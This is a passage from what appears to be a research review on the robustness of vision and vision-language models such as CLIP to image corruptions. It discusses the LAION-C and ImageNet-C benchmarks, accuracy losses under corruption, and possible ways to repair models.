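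AutoFT is not yet a repair method for corruptions, since none of the nine shifts is a simulated corruption and the shifted examples are a general sample, not images that the model got wrong. DARTSRepair gives reason to doubt that using failures only to choose the training loss would work, because using them only to choose an architecture barely helped. But the loss may be a better choice than the architecture because it directly controls how far the weights move from the original, which matters for the feature distortion discussed earlier. An experiment could choose the loss using fog failures, then test whether it also helps under snow and how much accuracy it loses on clean images.

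### Corruptions that web-trained models have already seen

ImageNet-C is a problematic test for CLIP and its successors because, as Li and colleagues pointed out, the web images these models were trained on already contain most of its corruptions.

Their alternative, LAION-C, uses distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- a mosaic that rebuilds the picture from small images of similar colour;
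- a glitch effect with shifted segments and colours;
- bent vertical lines in place of the picture's surfaces;
- overlapping geometric shapes;
- stickers cut from other images;
- a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares.

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that the distortions in LAION-C are less familiar than the corruptions in ImageNet-C. First, they easily found web images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. Second, models scored much lower on LAION-C. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a vision transformer could only guess. The third comparison avoids that problem by using a standard distance between the average features of two image collections. LAION, a large web collection, was about 70 from LAION-C but only about 40 from ImageNet-C.

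Nineteen people also classified the distorted images, in 11,400 trials. The best models matched or outperformed the best of these people. This is a considerable change from the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, in which networks beat people on the corruptions used in training but often failed on others.

A web-trained model's familiarity with corruptions such as fog is useful to a developer, but it makes transfer harder to measure. If repairing the model for noise also improves its accuracy on blur, the repair may have taught it something about blur or only brought out what it had already learned. LAION-C's distortions would be a better test of whether a repair teaches the model something new, but they include mosaics of small photographs, which cameras are unlikely to produce, so a good score on them has little practical value in itself.

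### Vision-language and multimodal models

Including corrupted images in the training data does not guarantee that a model will be robust to them. *Uniformity First* tested a version of CLIP trained on LAION and found it still vulnerable to the ImageNet-C corruptions. The paper also tried naming the corruption in the text that CLIP compares with the image, for example by adding "corrupted by" and a description of the fault. This did not recover the lost accuracy, so the text's failure to mention the corruption does not fully explain the loss.

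The losses can be large. In *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), unadapted CLIP correctly classifies 61.1% of images in CIFAR-10-C, 35.8% in CIFAR-100-C and 24.5% in ImageNet-C. The paper's method, which adapts the model as test images arrive, raises these figures to 77.9%, 53.3% and 36.1%, with the best accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each collection. The adapted model still misclassifies almost two thirds of the ImageNet-C images. Li and colleagues found average accuracies near or above 60% on ImageNet-C, but their models chose among 16 broad classes instead of 1,000, and many had been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

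*Mint* offers an explanation of how corruption affects CLIP. As a corruption gets stronger, the lists of numbers that represent the images move closer together, both within a class and between classes. Suppose clean images of cats lie around 0 on some scale and clean images of dogs around 10. Under heavy noise, they might lie around 4 and 6, close enough for small variations to confuse them. The spread between classes closely tracked accuracy. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the encoder uses part of its representation to encode the corruption, which dilutes the features that distinguish the classes. A repair could aim to restore the spread between classes.

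Results for multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, are more mixed. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that these models are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain many examples of them, but are affected more by noise, snow and some kinds of blur. The paper also found that the models' written answers appeared more robust than the internal image features behind them. The answers made poor use of the visual information even on clean images, so they changed less when that information was damaged. A stable score under corruption can therefore be a sign of weakness on clean images.

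*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found no simple link between a model's robustness and its number of parameters. It tested 11 models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on 42 corruptions at three severities, plus seven other alterations, and found weaknesses specific to each family. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of 84 CLIP models found that the design of the image encoder strongly affects sensitivity to blur, and that fine-tuning can weaken a model's useful reliance on shape. Fine-tuning is the most obvious way to repair a model, so a repair could have this side effect.

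*VisMoDAl* (2025) is closer to repair. It is a visual tool that lets people inspect how corruptions change an image-captioning model's output and then choose data augmentation to correct the problem. People do the work that clustering and style transfer do in DeepRepair. This may suit captioning, because a caption can be wrong in many ways. But the process starts from a person's judgement about patterns of error rather than a fixed set of labelled failures.

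No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repaired a vision-language model with a small set of labelled, corrupted failures and then tested it on held-out failures, other corruptions and clean images. The low-rank additions described earlier would make such a repair practical, and CLIP's 24.5% on ImageNet-C leaves plenty of failures to collect. Measuring the loss of clean accuracy would be harder than for a classifier with ten classes, because the same model may read signs, count objects and describe scenes. A repair for foggy photographs would need clean tests of all the tasks that people use the model for.
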